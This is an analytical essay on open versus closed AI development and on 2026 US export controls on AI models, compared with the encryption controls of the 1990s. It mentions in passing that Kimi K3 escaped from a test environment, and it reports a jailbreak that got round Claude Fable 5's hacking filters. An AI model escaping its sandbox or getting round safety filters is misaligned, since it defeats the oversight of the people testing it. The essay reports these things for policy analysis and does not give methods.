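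One reply was that a single group could defeat the plan by using everyone else's discoveries and keeping its own secret. Another commenter mentioned the NSA, whose secret community is large and well funded enough to rely less than others on public sharing. A third worry was that if AI could improve itself very rapidly, more competitors would make it more likely that one of them would switch on a system without adequate precautions.

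Goertzel and Pitt also distrusted small groups that claim to know what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". Outsiders could take over such a group or force it to hand over its work, and a member could defect for money or after a quarrel. Closed development therefore does not reliably protect against malicious people. Goertzel and Pitt also expected open development to find more mistakes, because more people would examine the design. That benefit is smaller for models whose weights nobody can interpret, though outsiders can still test them.

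They called their preference for openness intuitive, accepted that terrorists might copy an open project, and thought it impossible to weigh the risks rigorously. They were also building an open-source AGI system, OpenCog, so they had a stake in the answer.

### The short run and the long run

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University, tried to weigh these effects more systematically in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016; journal publication 2017). He uses "openness" mainly to mean promptly releasing all source code and freely publishing algorithms and ideas. The paper reaches opposite conclusions for the short run and the long run.

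In the short run, openness lets more people use existing techniques at little cost, and Bostrom judges almost every form of it beneficial. The effect on progress is less clear over a period long enough for new research. A rule forcing companies to share everything could reduce their research spending, because they could no longer charge for their discoveries. A single laboratory that chose to be more open would probably speed progress, since others could build on its work.

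Bostrom considers two long-term problems. The control problem is how to make very advanced AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem is how to get the people who hold such AI to use it for the common good. Openness makes the control problem harder by bringing competitors closer together. Suppose a laboratory finishes a very powerful system and needs six more months to make it safe. If its competitors are less than six months behind, it loses the lead by waiting. The more competitors there are, the more likely one of them is to skip the safety work. A laboratory would face the same pressure if the safe version of its system ran a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

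On the political problem, openness makes it less likely that one small group will keep the benefits of AI for itself. But it also makes worldwide coordination harder, which Bostrom considers dangerous if a future weapon is cheap to make and very expensive to defend against. If many independent owners had such a weapon, somebody would eventually use it, by accident or on purpose.

Openness could help either large or small organisations, depending on what is scarce. Bostrom gives a simple model in which a researcher has each necessary idea at a rate *r* per year. Over *y* years, a lone researcher finds a given idea with probability 1 − e^(−ry), and a team of *n* researchers with probability 1 − e^(−rny). If an AI needs *k* ideas, the probability of finding them all is, in either case, the probability for one idea raised to the power *k*.

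If finding a given idea takes an average of one hundred years of work, a lone researcher has about a 4.9% chance of finding it within five years. A team of ten has a 39% chance, making it about eight times as likely to succeed. If the AI needs three ideas and everyone works in secret, the team is more than 500 times as likely to find them all. If others have already published two of the three, the team's advantage falls back to about eight times, so openness helps small groups when ideas are scarce.

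When computing power is scarce, openness about ideas favours those with the most computers, including the governments and large companies that Tyler expected to want secrecy. An organisation with a large lead in computing can publish its research and lose little.

Bostrom also expects outsiders to improve safety if they can examine AI systems. Developers get frequent evidence of what a system can do but much less evidence of whether it is safe, so optimism distorts their judgement of its safety more than their judgement of its abilities. Outsiders may correct this bias, and they may care more about safety than developers do because they have less to gain from a more powerful product.

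Because of these effects, Bostrom gives different advice for different kinds of openness. Sharing safety methods and information about risks is clearly good, provided it does not reveal too much else. Openness about a project's goals is also good because it builds trust. Openness about capabilities helps governments and the public prepare, but may intensify competition. Sharing science and code is good in the short run but could be dangerous near the arrival of very advanced AI.

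A laboratory might therefore start open and close later, but Bostrom notes that a promise of openness is worth little if the laboratory can withdraw it when it matters most. OpenAI's early openness, for example, did not commit it to sharing its best models later.

Bostrom did not discuss releasing weights separately, and it is hard to fit into his advice. Released weights let outsiders study a real system closely, which helps safety research, but they also give every competitor a finished model. By Bostrom's reasoning, the harm depends on how near the model is to the level where the control problem becomes critical. People who expect AI to reach that level soon have more reason to oppose releases they would have welcomed in 2016.

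### Sincere fear and commercial interest

A company's conduct is a better guide to its motives than its public statements, which will sound much the same whether it fears open release or merely profits from preventing it.

| Question | What sincere fear predicts | What self-interest predicts |
|---|---|---|
| When did the company begin to object to openness? | Before open competitors threatened its sales | When they began to threaten its sales |
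| Which models would it restrict? | Any sufficiently dangerous model, including its own | Open models, or those of competitors |
| How does it treat its own riskiest models? | It delays or limits them, even at a cost | It sells them as widely as it can |
| What does it do with safety methods? | It shares them, even with competitors | It keeps them as a selling point |
| What would change its position? | Test results | Nothing, because it finds a new objection |

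Some evidence suggests that advocates of closed AI sincerely fear open release. In 2016, when OpenAI had nothing to sell, Sutskever wrote to Musk about becoming less open. The tests that Amodei proposed would cover closed models too, and he pointed to research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training open-weight models to be safer. A company that only wanted its open competitors to disappear would have little reason to help make their models acceptable.

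Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos in April fits both a safety motive and a commercial one. The company lost some sales, but giving selected organisations early access also advertised the model's power. Statements against a company's interest are more informative. According to Uren, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that distillation could not explain away Kimi K3's performance. That weakened a complaint OpenAI had made to policymakers.

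Moonshot AI has a commercial interest in open release and publishes its best models, yet it gave up some of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before releasing it. This suggests that the danger of misuse is more than an excuse invented by closed laboratories. Moonshot AI also had a political reason to look responsible, since the White House had accused it of using banned chips and K3 had escaped from a test environment in August. Britain's AI Security Institute has no model to sell, so its warning about irreversible misuse is harder to dismiss as self-interest.

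The heads of a laboratory may sincerely believe that AI is safer in their hands than in anyone else's and still be wrong. Bostrom remarks that most groups will consider themselves exceptionally altruistic and careful whether or not they are, and that this belief can easily be used to rationalise staying closed.

A company that feared open models and one that merely wanted fewer competitors could both ask for mandatory tests, so support for them is weak evidence of motive. The company's response to an unfavourable result would be better evidence. If an open-weight model passed and the company's own closed model failed, a company motivated by safety would accept the open release and hold back its own product.

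## Export controls on AI models compared with those on cryptography

In early June 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that the government should have the power to block a model that outside testers had found too dangerous. Days later the Commerce Department used export law, which earlier officials had used against encryption, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. Anthropic kept its weights private, and the department did not restrict published weights.

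### The 2025 rule on model weights

The Biden administration made the first attempt to control the export of AI models in January 2025, during its last days in office, with its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which dealt mostly with chips. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the framework divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies got preferential access, countries under an arms embargo could get almost nothing, and everyone else faced a cap on the computing power they could import.

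The framework also required a licence to export model weights, but only those of advanced closed models. A developer would have needed permission to send the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to any country, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs the licensing system, used the amount of computing as a rough measure of a model's ability. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach the threshold, so 10,000 such chips would take just under four months.

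The 2025 framework required no licence to export open weights, however capable the model. This followed the long-standing "published exclusion", under which US export controls generally do not cover information and software already available to the public. In the 1990s, officials withheld that exclusion from electronic encryption software, which made the controls harder on people who published. The 2025 framework was instead harder on companies that kept their weights secret, because they needed a licence to move them to a data centre abroad.

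Hardly anyone had to comply with the framework. On 13 May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule, and the under secretary in charge, Jeffrey Kessler, told staff not to enforce it, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Woodward and Rogoyski treat the rule as rescinded from that point, but a year later the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) still described a policy of non-enforcement. The difference had no practical effect on developers, but it left the government without a working rule for AI models in June 2026, so officials had to improvise.

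### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic had recently launched Claude Fable 5, a model for general use, and the more specialised Claude Mythos 5. Both were good at finding flaws in software, so Anthropic had put filters on Fable 5 to block hacking requests. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a researcher at Amazon found a way round the filters, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials. Amazon is one of Anthropic's main investors and supplies it with computing power.

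The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks said it made a "cyber weapon" usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also said that government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the filters before launch without finding a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. Both accounts could be partly true, since a jailbreak that found minor flaws in one demonstration might find worse ones if someone more skilled used it.

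On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement applied wherever the person lived, and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. This was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public consultation. The department had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

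Lutnick cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation that lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Businesses that had built the two models into their daily operations had to stop mid-task, and customers in allied countries had no contractual remedy, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

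On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, wrote to Lutnick. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether the department had followed the consultation process that the 2018 act requires before it controls an emerging technology, and whether other public models, including open-weight ones that remained unrestricted, had the same ability.

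Five days later Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government. Its programmers in Canada had lost access to the model they worked with, and the company asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside (CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*). Anthropic did not take part in the case.

### The partial release and the withdrawal

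Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes a second letter that Lutnick sent on 26 June. It allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5, its more specialised model, to a list of approved American organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5, which Anthropic had built for everybody and which far more people used, stayed under export controls.

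OpenAI, which received no export order, launched GPT-5.6 the same day. At the government's request, it gave the model first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

On 30 June the department withdrew the June controls on both models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic committed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, with an extra filter to block attempts to write attack code.

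Legion dropped its lawsuit within days (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). The case ended without a ruling on whether the order was lawful, much as the encryption cases ended after the government relaxed its rules. The Commerce Department never had to defend its reading of the law and can use it again.

### Why hosted access was a new target

Exporting usually means sending something out of the country. Under the deemed export rule, it also includes releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. Someone who uses a hosted model receives neither, because the weights and source code stay on the provider's computers.

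For years the bureau had agreed that this kind of service was not an export. Mayer Brown lists three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau told companies that foreigners could use software remotely without a licence as long as no technology or source code was transferred. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act to give the bureau power over remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

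It was also unclear what the department was controlling. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three possibilities: the model's weights, its answers, and any use of the running model. Weights fit most easily into export law, but a rule about weights would affect only foreign employees who handle them, not customers.

The regulations could more plausibly cover the models' answers. They define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer containing a working cyberattack might qualify, and it certainly reaches the user. But Lutnick's letter named the models and did not mention particular answers or the controlled items they might help someone build. A ban on all foreign use would also require evidence that Anthropic's filters were failing, which was the point in dispute.

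The department's best argument that access itself is an export is that distillation turns access into a slow transfer of the model's ability. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, replies with an analogy to ordinary software. The deemed export rule covers source code but expressly leaves out binaries. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not turn a binary into a release, the possibility of distillation should not turn a model's answer into one. The essay also cites a 2016 rule in which the bureau excluded merely potential access to technology.

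This argument is strong legally but weaker in practice. Rebuilding source code from a binary takes a skilled person a long time for each program, whereas laboratories now routinely use distillation in training. Congress could reasonably decide to treat the two differently, but as of June it had not done so.

The military intelligence ground also fit the order poorly, because the regulation concerns particular countries, while the order applied equally to a Chinese intelligence officer and to Legion's programmers in Canada. Mayer Brown accepts that models able to write attack code could plausibly attract foreign spies, but finds no precedent for using that ground to restrict all foreigners.

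Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the published exclusion, since the public was already using Fable 5. That defence looks doubtful, because millions of people can use a service without having a copy of the software behind it. The exclusion suits a model like GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, much better.

### Why control fell on a closed model

Lutnick's letter worked because one company held the weights and could turn the models off. On 13 June, the day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with its weights under the MIT licence. If Lutnick had sent Z.ai the same letter a week later, the company could have closed its hosted service, but every downloaded copy would have kept working.

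Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon is another possible explanation. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 two weeks later suggest that officials were worried about more than one company. But OpenAI received a request rather than an order, so the quarrel may still have led to harsher treatment of Anthropic.

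In either case, the government had more power over developers who could already refuse requests and close accounts than over those who had given up that control. The same was true of the 1990s encryption controls, except that officials then also tried to stop publication.

The government could still intervene before an American developer publishes a model. It could send Meta or Nvidia an "is informed" letter just before a release as easily as it sent one to Anthropic. Such a letter would raise the constitutional question in Daniel Bernstein's case, whether officials may require a licence for publication. The judges who ruled for Bernstein treated source code as a way of expressing ideas. People do not read model weights as expressions of ideas, so a court might protect the publication of AI models less strongly.

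### The August framework

The executive order of 2 June promised a voluntary system in which developers could show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. Officials described the resulting framework to the leading laboratories at a closed White House meeting on 4 August, and did not plan to publish it. It applies to closed models, which companies may submit for review on agreed security terms, and its text reportedly includes a statement that nothing in it restricts open models after release (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*).

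Press accounts seem to disagree about whether the exemption covers Chinese models. Axios concluded that the administration had distinguished between American open and closed models, and described its approach to Chinese ones as unresolved. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that officials had told the companies that Chinese open-weight models would not face the tests either. CNN's *Open vs. closed* reported the same, adding that open models were excluded "at least for now".

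Testing AI models and restricting Chinese ones are separate decisions. The tests exclude all open-weight models, whatever their country of origin. Other laws govern whether Americans may keep using Chinese models, a question Axios described as unresolved. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was for cooperation before release, and that the dispute over Chinese models was about access and government purchasing. One option was to put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations with which Americans may not trade certain goods without a licence. Officials told CNN that they were not preparing a ban.

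The exemption for open models is odd on safety grounds, because no one can stop an open model after it is published. Chinese laboratories have little reason to seek Washington's approval and would not have joined voluntary tests, but Nvidia, Meta and Amazon might have. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of "a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, thought the framework could unintentionally help Chinese open-source companies.

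Another reason is that officials disliked regulation in general. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said a regulatory regime would be obsolete 48 hours after completing the necessary process. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, favoured an independent agency, modelled on the body that supervises American stockbrokers, in which AI companies would have a large say over safety reviews.

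### Whether Beijing might restrict its own models

The exemption matters less if China stops its companies from publishing model weights. Woodward and Rogoyski warn governments against treating Chinese open weights as permanent protection from American pressure, because Beijing could restrict later models. It might do so, for example, if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

China already has the means to restrict the release of AI models. According to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), companies there must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before offering an AI service to the public, and more than 700 models had been registered by the end of 2025. Beijing also steers companies informally. After Washington allowed some exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, Chinese officials discouraged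 Chinese laboratories from buying it, to create demand for domestic chips.

Chinese laboratories have nevertheless continued releasing model weights. Moonshot AI released those of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, after reducing the model's hacking ability. Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed that month, but this is weak evidence of government pressure, because Alibaba gave no reason and the model was good enough to sell. If Beijing blocked new releases, people could still use the models they had already downloaded, but those would gradually fall behind newer ones.

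### How far open models are behind

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend on what people measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, compares open models with the best publicly available closed ones using scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, about six. In October, before K3.1 Pro came out, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

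Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart measured skill instead of time. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise their July assessment of Kimi K3, which covered two kinds of task:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining full control in 41 tasks based on recent flaws in a browser component | 0 tasks | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
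| Complete attacks on that network in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7, for the strongest |

The evaluators turned off the closed models' system-level safeguards, so the comparison measures what the models could do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. K3's score on the browser tasks, where it made some progress but did not gain full control, is also based on a single test.

The last row gives a rough idea of the time involved. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that no public model had completed a realistic attack on a simulated company from beginning to end. K3, an open-weight model, completed one in July. If the two simulations were similarly difficult, an open model reached this level within four months of that report. But K3 succeeded far less often than the best closed models, which would matter to an attacker.

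These figures imply that barring foreigners from every American closed model would delay their access to similar general abilities by about three months, and to similar hacking abilities by perhaps six. A ban on American open weights would add no delay, because the best Chinese open model is ahead of the best American one. A ban on using Chinese open weights in the United States would move law-abiding users from three months behind to six. It would not affect criminals, who would download the Chinese models anyway.

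The real delay could be somewhat longer, since companies sometimes hold a model back before release, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April. It is still much shorter than in the 1990s, when export rules delayed strong encryption on many foreign websites by several years. A few months may be useful if defenders use them to repair software, but they are much less useful to an intelligence agency that hopes to keep an advantage for a decade.

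### Cryptography and AI side by side

| | Cryptography in the 1990s | AI models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of copying | Very easy, and a printed book was enough | Easy once the weights are public, though the largest files exceed a terabyte; closed weights never leave the provider's control |
| Cost of recreating | A skilled programmer could work from published methods | Enormous for a leading model, though distillation reduces it |
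| Dependence on scarce chips | None for ordinary use | Heavy for training, and considerable for running the largest models |
| Legal protection of publication | Appeal judges treated source code as speech, without a final ruling; the published exclusion did not cover encryption in electronic form | The published exclusion covers open weights; the constitutional question remains open |
| Civilian demand | Small at first, then growing with online commerce | Already large when the first order came |
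| Who opposed control | Software companies, academics and civil-liberties groups | Chip makers, software companies, start-ups and customers, with alarm from allied governments |

The main reason to expect a different outcome for AI is that leading models take far more resources to build than encryption software did. Philip Zimmermann wrote PGP alone, and by 1999 hundreds of foreign companies made products about as good as American ones. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training the most advanced AI models grows by two to three and a half times every year, and that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing used for the most advanced systems. A government that wants to stop a third country from training a leading model therefore has a far easier job than the NSA had with encryption.

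A government can do much more to prevent people from training an AI model than it could ever do to prevent them from writing a cipher, but it can do no more to recall a released model than to recall a published cipher. Open weights also need less work before people can use them. Anyone who wanted strong encryption abroad still had to build it into a useful product, and most software companies waited to do so, whereas open weights are already a nearly finished product.

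The AI controls also conflicted with civilian demand much sooner. Encryption controls had existed for decades before millions of people wanted the products they restricted. The June order cut off working businesses on its first evening, and the government withdrew it after 18 days.

### The argument that control will fail again

Woodward and Rogoyski think that export controls work poorly on software because people can copy it at almost no cost, and that open weights have the same problem. They add that experts can take their knowledge to another country.

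Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China then spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Woodward and Rogoyski expect the same reaction to AI, because no promise of access from Washington can be fully credible after June. The comparison holds for governments' motives but less well for their means, because many that could help pay for satellites cannot afford to train leading models year after year and are more likely to download one.

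Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that denying technology to rivals has already failed with chips. The United States tightened limits on chip sales to China over three years, while the gap between the two countries' models narrowed. Chinese open models made up under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, in late 2024 and about 61% of use among the top models there in 2026. Singapore's national model builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe two releases as responses to American policy, GLM-5.2 the day after the June order and an open model from Rio de Janeiro's city government a day later.

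Nobody trains such a model overnight, so the order affected at most when and how these developers announced their work. OpenRouter's customers shop around for models, so they are a poor sample of all users. The narrowing gap is also ambiguous, because it might have narrowed faster if Chinese laboratories could have bought any chip they wanted. Graylin and Rosenwasser are more convincing about trust. Foreign customers saw in June that they could lose a hosted American model in one evening, which gave them a reason to prefer weights they could keep. Even Palantir advised its customers to use open models so they could control their own fate.

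Another objection is that an order barring foreign nationals from a model can lock out many of the people who would have to repair it. Up to 70% of technical staff at the leading American laboratories were born abroad, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5 only. The restriction on Fable 5, the model with the reported jailbreak, still covered them until the department withdrew it on 30 June.

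### The argument that other points of control remain

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, the narrow points a technology has to pass through. For AI, the obvious chokepoint is advanced chips. Amodei's request to stop chip sales and smuggling to China targets the same chokepoint, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in making that request.

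Gomes cites Epoch AI figures showing that the United States has about three quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters, and China about 15%. Encryption didn't need such hardware, since any personal computer could run it. A country short of chips must train fewer models or wait longer for each one, and any delay gives others time to prepare.

Smuggling weakens this argument. Gomes reports that American prosecutors broke up a network that had used false shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The case of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is harder to interpret. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of illegally obtaining Nvidia's Blackwell chips, while Bloomberg has reported that it uses about 20,000 Nvidia chips through an agreement with Alibaba. If Kratsios is right, the controls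 did not keep restricted chips from Moonshot. But they still hinder a company that has to smuggle chips or rent them from a competitor, and it might have published a stronger model sooner without them.

Chip controls are less effective against people who only want to run a model. The cost of getting answers from a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to Stanford University's figures in Gomes. As costs fall, a model that needs a rack of restricted chips at its release will later run on unrestricted hardware. For now, most people reach the largest open models through hosting companies, which governments can regulate. The Trump administration discussed making American hosts liable for breaches involving Chinese models.
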